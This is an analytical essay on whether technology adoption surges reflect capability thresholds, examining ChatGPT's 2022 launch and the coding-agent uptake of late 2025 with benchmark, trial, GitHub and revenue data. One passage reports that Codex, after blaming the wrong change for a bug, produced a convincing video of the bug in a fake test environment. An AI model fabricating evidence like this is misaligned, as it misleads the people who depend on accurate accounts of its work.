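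Factories were slow to adopt electric motors mostly because of their buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Machines had to stand close to the shafts, and factories often had several floors to keep the shafts short. Replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel but left this layout in place. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, house them in light single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the others. This required a new plant, and owners had little reason to scrap an old one that still ran.

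The threshold argument may still hold if the threshold was the combined cost of the motor and the new factory, and owners switched once the whole investment paid off. But someone who watched only the quality of motors would have predicted the boom decades too early. Firms that have to reorganise their records and procedures before AI helps much are in a similar position to those factory owners, while a programmer who can install a coding agent in a few minutes is not.

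### What a fair sample would need

People remember the reaper, the tractor and the digital camera because they succeeded. If a hundred technologies improved steadily and twenty of them spread in a burst, someone who read only about those twenty would see steady improvement before every burst. Without knowing about the eighty that spread slowly, stayed in a niche or failed, the reader might put the chance that steady improvement leads to a burst near 100% instead of 20%.

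"Discontinuous progress in history" (2020), a survey by AI Impacts, avoids part of this problem by starting from measures of performance rather than stories of adoption. The researchers examined nearly forty technological trends and looked for events that advanced a measure by more than a century of progress at the previous rate. They found ten clear cases, including the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive energy per unit of weight. Because the researchers sought out likely jumps, jumps this large are probably less common among technologies in general.

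The survey supports the first half of the threshold argument, that performance usually improves without enormous leaps. It doesn't test the second half, about adoption, because it tracked what technologies could do and not how many people used them. If enormous leaps are rare and bursts of adoption are common, most bursts must have some other cause. Crossing a threshold is one possible cause, and word of mouth is another.

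A fair test would list technologies when they first went on sale, before anyone knew which would succeed. Each would need yearly data on quality and price, a threshold set in advance from something other than sales, and the share of potential users who had adopted it. The researcher would also have to define "sudden" in advance, such as going from 10% to 90% adoption in under ten years, and then check whether adoption sped up near the threshold more often than at other times.

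The closest existing resource may be a data set by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, which covers about a hundred technologies in some 160 countries over two centuries. It records how much each country used a technology but not how good the technology was at the time, and it includes few technologies that failed.

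## ChatGPT in November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people used it in the first five days. It is the usual example of an AI that improved steadily and became popular suddenly. It is easier to study than the reaper or the tractor because OpenAI had been selling closely related models for two years, and the people who built ChatGPT soon explained what they had changed.

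### What people could use before

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, continues whatever text it gets. To get a question answered, users had to write a passage that the answer would naturally continue, often beginning with a few worked examples. According to Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?*, the press greeted GPT-3 with waves of fear and enthusiasm, and people shared its writing widely on Twitter. But few people who saw it could try the model, because OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021. After that, anyone in a supported country could open an account and use the Playground, a web page for developers with a text box and a panel of technical settings. New accounts came with $18 of credit, enough for a couple of hundred thousand words.

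In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model on its API, which developers use to connect their software to its models. InstructGPT responds to plain requests because OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and InstructGPT learns to write answers that the second model rates highly.

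"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022) compared OpenAI's InstructGPT with GPT-3 on requests that API customers had submitted. Human raters preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that supplied all the information needed, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

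A newer base model, GPT-3.5, finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI released versions that could follow instructions through its API the same year. An engineering manager interviewed in *Inside OpenAI* (Gergely, 2023) said that about 30 engineers ran all the company's products that summer, including a code-writing system and an image generator. Sales were small, with internal documents cited in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) projecting revenue of just under $30 million for the year. That equals a year of payments from about 125,000 people at $20 a month, the price OpenAI later set for a ChatGPT subscription.

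Other companies had chatbots too. Google had shown LaMDA in 2021 but let only a small number of people try it. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, free and with a chat window. It got attention mainly for insulting Meta's chief executive and repeating falsehoods. In mid-November Meta released a demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and took it down within days because it produced inaccurate text. Teo reports in *ChatGPT just turned one* that Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's developers, brought up Galactica a year later when he explained why OpenAI had expected so little.

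### What the release added

OpenAI trained ChatGPT much as it had trained InstructGPT, but on conversations. Contractors wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue. The contractors then ranked alternative replies to messages from real conversations with the chatbot.

OpenAI illustrated the difference by asking InstructGPT and ChatGPT about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then offered to imagine how he would have reacted. ChatGPT could also ask for missing details and take corrections, so users could fix a badly worded request without starting over.

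The other change was the web page. People could use ChatGPT for free, without adjusting settings or writing examples. At a conference in March 2023, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the interface "super simple", according to IoT World Today's *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT didn't yet save past conversations, and that feature was the first thing users asked for.

OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and that it might fail to answer a question but answer it correctly when the question was slightly reworded. ChatGPT still had most of the flaws that had made earlier models unreliable.

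### What the makers said about its ability

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published in MIT Technology Review, draws on interviews with four of the people who built it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that ability on standard benchmarks didn't "differ substantially between the models", but that ChatGPT was easier to use and better at working out what people wanted. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Fedus gave the training more credit, saying the conversational data turned out to have a big effect, though the team hadn't wanted to present ChatGPT as a fundamental advance.

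These statements are consistent because benchmark designers do much of the prompt writing that ordinary users found difficult. They word each question carefully, often include solved examples, and specify the form of the answer, so a model gets no credit for also coping with a stranger's vague question. Independent tests broadly support Schulman. "A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models" (2023) compared six models on 21 sets of language-understanding questions and found no steady improvement from one to the next. It concluded that training on human feedback made the models' answers more human-like but worsened their performance on some tasks. The chat model it tested was a slightly later version than the one OpenAI launched.

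OpenAI's staff weren't impressed by ChatGPT before the launch. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the autumn of 2022 the company shelved the chatbot to work on assistants for particular professions, and brought it back only when those failed to catch on internally. Kahn adds that OpenAI lacked the data to train the specialised assistants, and that early testers of the general chatbot weren't sure what to talk to it about. Mark Chen recalled on a podcast from OpenAI (2025) that Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, asked ChatGPT ten hard questions the night before the launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable.

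Accounts of the private test differ. Schulman told Heaven that the testers had a positive impression, but he told Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had liked it and none had raved. Brockman remembers about 200 testers whom OpenAI had to pay. Fedus told The Verge (2024) that about a tenth of the early group used it every day, and a colleague remembered two founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. These accounts may be of different groups, but together they suggest that a few people loved the product and most found it merely pleasant.

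OpenAI's staff had also seen GPT-4, a better model that had finished training in August. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman says that a new model makes the previous one look so bad that he can't imagine anyone wanting it. He had expected GPT-4 to change the world, but he says he was wrong not to expect people to want GPT-3.5.

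Before the launch, OpenAI's Greg Brockman predicted a single tweet thread with 5,000 likes, according to a press account quoted in New Savanna (2023). Employees who bet on the number of users in the first week guessed no higher than 100,000, according to another account, quoted in Willison (2023). They knew what the model could do because they had built it and tested it for months, but they misjudged how good it had to be before strangers would want it.

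### How many people used it

The best-known figure, 100 million users in two months, is an outside estimate from a study by the bank UBS, which relied on web-traffic data from Similarweb. Hu (2023) reported it for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. The figures for the first month and for daily visitors come from the same study, as reported in Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January*.

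| Period | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| First five days | more than 1 million users | OpenAI |
| First month | 57 million monthly users | UBS |
| January 2023 | 100 million monthly users | UBS |
| January 2023 | 13 million visitors on an average day | UBS, from Similarweb data |
| November 2023 | more than 100 million weekly users | OpenAI |

Even the UBS estimate is uncertain. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) cites 123 million from a UBS note and describes the figure both as active users and as unique visitors. These measures differ, since traffic data can count someone with a phone and a laptop twice, and someone who glanced at the page once counts as a visitor. A Pew Research Center poll from March 2023 found that 14% of American adults had tried ChatGPT. That is more than 35 million people, which makes a worldwide total of around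 100 million plausible.

UBS also compared ChatGPT with TikTok, which took nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram, which took two and a half years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the apps, because a website is quicker to try than an app that has to be downloaded, and Instagram started in 2010, when far fewer people had smartphones. But these differences could hardly explain the gap of more than two years between ChatGPT and Instagram.

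The daily figure helps show how often people used ChatGPT, as well as how many tried it. If 13 million people visited on an average day in January and 100 million visited during the month, the average visitor came on about four days out of 31. With 123 million monthly visitors, the average is a little over three. On the 100 million estimate, about 13% of January's visitors used ChatGPT on a typical day, close to the tenth of early testers who used it daily. The two measures aren't identical, but they suggest that the public liked ChatGPT about as much as the testers had. OpenAI's forecasts were wrong mainly about how many people would try it.

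### Four explanations

One explanation for ChatGPT's success is that training had made its answers reliable enough to be useful. Schulman suggested to Manke that ChatGPT was "maybe slightly above threshold" because it made things up less often. If so, people who had tried GPT-3 should have given up because its answers were poor, and should have returned in large numbers when better models became available through the API. After the launch, any rival with equally good answers should also have done well.

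BlenderBot 3 supports this explanation, because it was free, had a chat window and still failed. But the timing is a serious problem for it. The biggest improvement that raters noticed, from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, reached API customers ten months before ChatGPT, and no surge followed. OpenAI also put an improved GPT-3.5 model on the API two days before ChatGPT, and it attracted far less interest. OpenAI had checked ChatGPT's factual accuracy only in what Schulman called limited evaluations, where it did slightly better than other models.

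A second explanation is that the chat interface made a capable model easy to use. If so, GPT-3 should have been popular before November 2022 mainly with people who could write prompts or software, and with customers of products that did the prompting for them. That is roughly what happened. In 2021 OpenAI counted tens of thousands of developers on its platform. GitHub's Copilot, which used OpenAI's code model to suggest the next lines while a programmer typed, had more than 1.2 million users during its year-long free preview, and they didn't need to learn how to write prompts.

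The private test is evidence that the interface alone was not enough. Most testers were lukewarm, even though they had the newly trained model in a free chat window. The window was easy to type into but didn't show them what to type.

The third explanation is the price. If it were right, GPT-3 would have had many more users had it been free, and free rivals would beat paid ones. But a new API account already included enough credit for weeks of casual use, so cost can't have kept many people from trying GPT-3 once the waiting list had gone. Free access removed any reason to hesitate, but it was expensive for OpenAI. Sam Altman put the computing cost at "single-digit cents" per chat. At two cents a chat and one chat per daily visitor, January 2023 would have cost about $8 million, over a quarter of the revenue the company had projected for all of 2022.

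The last explanation is that people showed each other what ChatGPT could do. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots, and told Manke that people got ideas from seeing how others used it. Seeing those examples would solve the testers' problem of not knowing what to ask. Tools also spread this way in the epidemic model of diffusion. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said on OpenAI's podcast that on the second day the surge seemed to be a local craze among Japanese Reddit users. We would expect such a craze if users recruit other users, although a news story or a popular post in one language could have the same effect.

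By this account, GPT-3 should have spread poorly despite its popular screenshots, because the people who saw them had to join a waiting list. That fits what happened in 2020. The account also predicts that rivals would struggle after ChatGPT's launch even with equally good models, because new users would go to the chatbot their friends were already showing them. Microsoft provided a partial test in February 2023, when it added a free chatbot based on GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. The chatbot ran on a stronger model than the free version of ChatGPT, but Bing's share of the search market rose by less than one percentage point over the following year. This is weak evidence for any of the explanations, because Microsoft at first made people join a waiting list, use its own browser and keep their conversations short, and search share doesn't measure chatbot use.

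Comparing the products suggests that the explanations work best in combination.

| Product | Handled plain requests well | Chat window | Open to the public for free | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | no | no | no | widely shared, little used by the public |
| InstructGPT, early 2022 | yes | no | trial credit | used by developers |
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | no | yes | US only | brief mockery |
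| ChatGPT's private test, 2022 | yes | yes | no | lukewarm testers |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | yes | yes | yes | a million users in five days |

Only ChatGPT had all three features, and it was the only good product that anyone who saw a screenshot could try right away. Five products that differ in several ways are too few to show how much each feature contributed. The table does show that neither good training nor a chat window was enough, and BlenderBot's failure shows that free access wasn't either. None of the products shows whether ChatGPT could have succeeded without free access.

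### How far this was a matter of design

Under the delegation rule, an AI that takes less time to brief and check can be less reliable and still worth using, so a design change can make a tool useful without making it more capable. Suppose a letter takes 20 minutes to write and a draft takes four minutes to check. If a good prompt with examples takes 12 minutes to prepare, the model has to succeed more than 80% of the time. If a one-minute request is enough, it has to succeed more than 25% of the time. A model that writes an acceptable letter 60% of the time would therefore have become worth using on the day the chat window appeared. Little would have changed for a developer who already had a stock of prompts.

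ChatGPT is thus good evidence that usefulness can rise abruptly while benchmark scores stay the same. But OpenAI brought this about by lowering the threshold for usefulness for millions of people at once, with a product decision that it could have made earlier or not at all. In the popular version of the argument, the threshold is fixed and capability climbs steadily until it passes it. It is also hard to say how much of the surge came from usefulness, because trying ChatGPT took only a few minutes and people had reason to do it out of curiosity even if they never found a use for it.

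Capability still affected when the surge could happen. Someone could have put a chat window on GPT-3 in 2020, but BlenderBot's reception suggests that people would soon have lost interest. By early 2022 OpenAI had models that followed instructions well, and it wasn't far ahead of other companies. Google was testing LaMDA internally, and by that summer Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, and decided not to release it. With several companies this close, some free chatbot would probably have caught on within a year or two whatever OpenAI did. A forecaster who followed the models closely could have predicted this in early 2022, but would have had to know that the specialised assistants were going to fail to predict that it would happen in November.

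OpenAI employees told Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati that use used to surge after every big upgrade, but that later improvements in the model's intelligence didn't seem to matter to most people who used the chatbot. If the employees are right, steady progress had already made the models good enough for the questions most people ask a chatbot. On the same podcast, Chen said more generally that no single level of capability makes a model useful to everyone.

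## Coding agents in the winter of 2025 to 2026

Coding agents were available for almost all of 2025. Anthropic introduced its agent, Claude Code, in February, and OpenAI's Codex came out a little later. Yet many programmers say agents became worth using during a few weeks around the end of November. They mostly credit better models, whereas ChatGPT's makers credited much of its success to ease of use.

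### What programmers reported

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, made the best-known version of this claim on 4 January. He felt that small improvements in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had taken the models "across an invisible capability line", suddenly putting many harder coding problems within reach. He dated both models to November, although GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. In a September talk, *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, he named GPT-5.1 rather than GPT-5.2.

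On the first anniversary of Opus 4.5, Willison gave a programmer's version of the delegation rule in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. He hadn't used Claude Code every day before that model, because he had to correct it so often that it didn't clearly save time. Opus 4.5 was the first model that usually got his everyday problems right.

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, made a stronger claim. In a post that Willison quoted on 26 February, he wrote that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In October he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents "just don't work" and to expect a decade of agents, not a year. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December.

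Karpathy's reversal is good evidence because he had publicly taken the opposite view only weeks earlier and had used agents both before and after. But he already gave agents a fifth of his coding in November, so he was getting some use out of them then. After the change, he still advised programmers to "watch them like a hawk", since agents made wrong assumptions and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He seems to describe agents whose mistakes had become easier to fix than the code was to write, but that still needed close checking.

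Willison collected similar reports. Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic, wrote that Opus 4.5 and its successors were ten times better than models released a few months earlier. Paul Ford, who used to run a software company, wrote in the New York Times that Claude Code suddenly got much better in November. He had it convert a data set, a job he would once have charged $350,000 for. He added that this happens only when his prompts work out. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, contributed code only occasionally between June and November, but far more from December to February.

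Willison collected these reports under a label for the November turning point, so the collection favours people who noticed one. Individual impressions are also unreliable. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the engineer Dan Luu ran many trials in which models had to speed up a piece of code. A single model's results varied so much that one standard deviation was larger than the gap between the averages of the best and worst OpenAI models he tested. Anyone who tries a new model twice can therefore easily misjudge it. Chance variation should produce contradictory reports, and Luu found plenty of those when GPT-5.5 came out. The winter's reports mostly agreed, which chance alone wouldn't explain, but people who had read that agents now worked may also have been more inclined to see it.

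### How far the scores moved

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives little sign of a special moment.

| Release | Model | ECI score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed by convention |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 145.2 to 148.3 |
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
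| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 148.0 to 152.7 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 151.7 to 155.1 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |

In Epoch AI's figures, Opus 4.5 only matched GPT-5, which had come out in August, and scored three points below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier. GPT-5.1, the other model Willison credits, scored no higher than GPT-5. The change programmers noticed was therefore not a jump in general capability at the frontier.

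People who used Claude Code did get a better model, since Opus 4.5 scored about three points higher than Sonnet 4.5. Three points raise a 50% success rate to 65% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and to 56% on one as flat as WeirdML. A gain of this size could make agents worthwhile for a task that needs 60% reliability, as Willison's argument requires. But Opus 4.6 then scored five points higher than Opus 4.5, so the size of the gain can't explain why people single out November. Either the smaller gain happened to cross a threshold that mattered, or something besides the model changed.

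Scores on coding tests show mixed gains. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source projects, Sonnet 4.5 reached 77.2% in September, and OpenAI reported 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.8% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 58.1%. Coding agents do most of their work through the command line, so Terminal-Bench may be closer to what users experienced.

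METR's time horizon also rose. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 was about five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. That is one doubling every 3.9 months, almost exactly the pace that the index's slope implies, but the estimate for Opus 4.5 is so uncertain that it is consistent with anything from slow progress to a huge jump. The 80% horizon less than doubled in those nine months, which is some evidence against a sudden improvement in reliability in particular.

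These horizons may not hold for real work either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI in 2026 to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart suggests.

### Why the change came when it did

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had used coding agents for six to nine months, writes in Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* that the improvement seemed to come weeks after Opus 4.5 was released on 24 November. He wouldn't be surprised if a small change to the product had caused it. If the model alone were responsible, regular users should have noticed the difference at release.

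Another possible explanation for the lag is that users take time to notice higher reliability. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 65%. A user would need about 65 tasks to be reasonably sure that the rate had risen. At three tasks per working day, that takes about a month, so if a model improved on 24 November, its regular users would have been convinced of the improvement around Christmas.

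Changes to the harness probably played some part. Long jobs used to fail because they exceeded the amount of text a model can work with at once. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to shorten its own record of the work and continue, a process it calls compaction, and Claude Code already had a version of this. A benchmark of short questions can't measure this gain. But a change to Claude Code can't fully explain the improvement, because Willison saw a similar one in OpenAI's Codex. Conffab's *WTF Happened in 2025?* (2026) credits both the new models and the new harnesses.

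Anthropic also cut the price of Opus by two-thirds, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, which cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The cut may have led people to switch from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus, so their results may have improved partly because of the price and partly because Opus itself was better. The cut mattered less to subscribers such as Ford, who paid a flat $200 a month, and it doesn't explain why people liked Codex more.

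Martin Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, points out that the Christmas break gave programmers who had been too busy to try the new models a couple of weeks to do so. Willison spent December experimenting and was ready to use the tools for his actual work in January. The break can explain why so many people tried agents at once, but not why they liked them. Growth also continued after the break. Anthropic said on 12 February, in a statement quoted by Willison, that the number of people using Claude Code each week had doubled since 1 January.

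Word of mouth is hard to separate from quality, because good tools get talked about. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, had checked on AI coding tools from time to time for two years and thought they were garbage. In January he heard that they were changing programming and tried them again. He built a lighting application for an audience of three people in a few days and found the tools astonishing. Word of mouth prompted him to look again, but it had not won him over to the earlier tools. He may, however, have tried an easier job this time.

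Some programmers already found agents useful enough to adopt. Luu reports that in 2025 he asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex identified the wrong change, then produced a convincing video of the bug in a fake test environment. He still liked the experience enough to use agents more and more. He dates his heavy use once to the middle or later part of 2025 and once to November, so his account is weak evidence that agents worked long before the winter. It does show that a user who is good at checking an agent's work can put up with a very unreliable agent.

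### Traces on GitHub

Records of what programmers did are better evidence than what they remember, and coding agents often leave a signature on their work. Programmers save changes to a project as commits and propose them to colleagues as pull requests, which someone reviews and then merges or rejects. Most public projects are on the website GitHub, where researchers can search commits and pull requests for these signatures.

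*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in mid-October 2025, and that the share was growing steeply. *Agentic Much?* (2026), which covers 128,018 projects, estimates 22% to 29% for February 2026. If the two estimates are comparable, the middle of the range rose from 17% to about 25% in four months, or about two percentage points a month. These agents hardly existed at the start of 2025, so the share must have grown by nearly two points a month on average before October as well, which means growth was not unusually fast over the winter.

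But this measure counts a project once it has any trace of an agent, whether the agent wrote one commit or all of them. So if existing users started giving agents four-fifths of their work, as Karpathy did, the share of projects would hardly change.

Commit counts should show such a change, but they disagree. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) estimated on 5 February that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits on GitHub and would write over 20% by the end of the year. Without a figure for November, we can't tell from the 4% when the growth happened. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories (project archives), found 850,157 Claude Code commits in data up to October 2025, and 886,122 in a later batch.

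These are totals for two periods, so the 4% difference between them can't be read directly as growth. If the first covers the eight months after Claude Code's launch and the second the six months to April 2026, as the name of the data set suggests, the monthly number rose by about 40%. That looks more like continued growth than a sudden change. However, the census only counts commits with a recognisable signature, which users can switch off.

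*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that the average number of commits per month in projects that adopted AI fell from 19.2 before adoption to 7.7 afterwards. Activity had been rising before adoption, and there was no reliable jump when it happened. People may have tried an agent and lost interest, but many projects slow down once the main work is done, and a programmer with an agent may finish one project and start another.

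### What trials of developers found

The best evidence on whether AI saves programmers time comes from two trials by METR. In the first, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks of an hour or two from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

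METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were now 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include no change in speed.

METR considers these numbers unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore left out the people and tasks that AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for this with assumptions that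 deliberately favoured AI, and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% in the raw data.

In early 2025 developers agreed to a trial in which they did half their tasks without AI, but later in the year many refused, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The refusals don't show that November was a turning point, because METR describes the use of agents as growing throughout 2025.

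A METR survey published in May 2026 asked people how much AI tools increased the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, which respondents estimated from memory, and 2 times for March 2026 (METR, 2026). These figures could fit either a large change during the winter or steady growth all year. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged themselves.

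### More code, few more releases

Developers can save time on a task without producing more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the output of developers who had adopted every type of tool, from code completion to agents that work alone, as a multiple of what they would have produced without them.

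| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model like Kremer's, in which people still have to review, combine and launch what the AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, meaning that extra code is a very poor replacement for human work. If code X and human effort H count equally, the model gives:

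output = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24%, and even an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. A programmer can therefore feel that everything has changed even though the number of finished products rises only modestly.

The same pattern appears in app stores. The number of new apps released has increased since the middle of 2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and less on Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four stores studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, where agents may have had more effect.

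The number of new apps began rising well before November, as did the number of pull requests. But the effect of AI tools on individual developers followed the dates of major model launches, which suggests that better models mattered. Launches also bring publicity, so curiosity could explain the pattern too.

### A reliability threshold or a wave of trial

If agents became reliable enough in November, usage should look different than if many people had just tried them at the same time.

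| Measurement | If agents became reliable enough | If people were mostly trying them |
|---|---|---|
| Use by the same people several months later | stays high or grows | falls after the first weeks |
| Habits of people who already used agents | they hand over longer jobs | they change little |
| Share of agents' pull requests that need no later fixes | rises | stays level or falls, as beginners submit more |
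| Old and new models in the same harness, with users unaware which they have | users do better with the new one | no difference |
| Countries where people work through late December | the same surge | a weaker surge |

The evidence on existing users favours a threshold. Karpathy, Willison and Lambert all had agents before November and changed how they worked. In METR's first trial, the 16 developers were 19% slower with AI, and the ten who returned for the second were 18% faster. But the confidence intervals overlap, the two groups aren't the same, and the first trial ended months before the winter. Microsoft gave its engineers Claude Code and a similar tool, GitHub Copilot CLI, in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the same engineer merged more pull requests in weeks of heavier use. That comparison removes differences between engineers,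 but a week with more coding to do would raise both tool use and merged pull requests even if the tools didn't help.

Anthropic's weekly users doubled, so interest didn't collapse after the holidays. The total doesn't show whether the people who came in December stayed, because new users could have made up for those who left. Only the companies have the records to track each month's new users separately.

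Of the available measurements, code quality is the most relevant to reliability, and the evidence on it is discouraging. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites a December 2025 analysis by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, that found an average of 10.8 problems in AI-assisted pull requests and 6.5 in others. It also cites records on 22,000 developers from the analytics firm Faros AI, in which review time, defects and incidents per pull request rose several times faster than completed work. These figures compare people with and without AI, or heavy users with light ones, so they don't show whether agents made fewer mistakes in January than in October. Total mistakes can also rise with use even if each piece of work is better.

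Merging is also a weak test. Maintainers accept many agents' pull requests, but *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that a merge doesn't prove the product is reliable. In one case it describes, an agent's program passed its numerical tests, and a physicist then found an invalid calculation in it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) uses a better measure, the fixes that people have to make after a merge, and draws on nearly a million agent pull requests from 2025. Comparing such fixes in the same projects in October and January would come close to a direct test.

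The cleanest test would be to randomly assign developers Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in the same version of Claude Code without telling them which. That would hold the harness, the price, the holiday and the gossip constant. Anthropic could run the test for as long as it keeps the old model available, though Luu's results suggest that each developer would have to do dozens of tasks with each model before the difference became noticeable.

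## User numbers, adoption surveys and revenue as signs of a threshold

GitHub traces and trials of developers couldn't show whether coding agents became reliable enough in the winter of 2025 to 2026 or whether many people simply tried them at once. User counts, adoption surveys and company revenue cover far more people. But most of these figures measure something other than usefulness, and the most striking come from companies trying to attract investors.

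### Changes in growth

A high number of users shows that people want a tool, not that the tool recently became good enough. Fast growth isn't much better evidence, because word of mouth alone can produce it. But the epidemic model does limit what such growth can look like. Dividing its equation by S, the share of people who have adopted, gives the growth rate:

(1/S)·dS/dt = n(1 − S)

The right-hand side only falls as S rises, so word of mouth about an unchanged tool can't make growth speed up. If growth speeds up, something else has changed, such as the tool, its price, its publicity or the method of counting users. If the cause was a better tool, growth should speed up after the improvement, first among people whose work the improvement affects. Growth should slow again once the people near the threshold have joined, but the level of adoption should stay higher.

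A company's total revenue growth can speed up even when the growth of each of its products is steady. Suppose a company earns $90 million from a product growing 20% a quarter and $10 million from one growing 150%. Total revenue grows 33% in the next quarter, 44% in the one after and 62% in the third. It is safer to look at each product separately.

Changes in growth rate are hard to see on an ordinary chart. A company that triples its revenue every year always seems to have taken off in the past few months, because the latest gains are the largest in dollars. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so growth at a steady rate appears as a straight line and a change in the rate appears as a bend.

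Anthropic's booked revenue shows the difference.

| Quarter | Revenue | Gain in dollars | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.38 billion | | |
| April to June 2025 | about $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | about 110% |
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | $0.6 billion | about 75% |
| October to December 2025 | about $2.05 billion | $0.7 billion | 48% |
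| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | $2.7 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

The first figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), and most of the others come from Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). The two approximate revenue figures follow from the nine-month totals and the growth rates Anthropic published.

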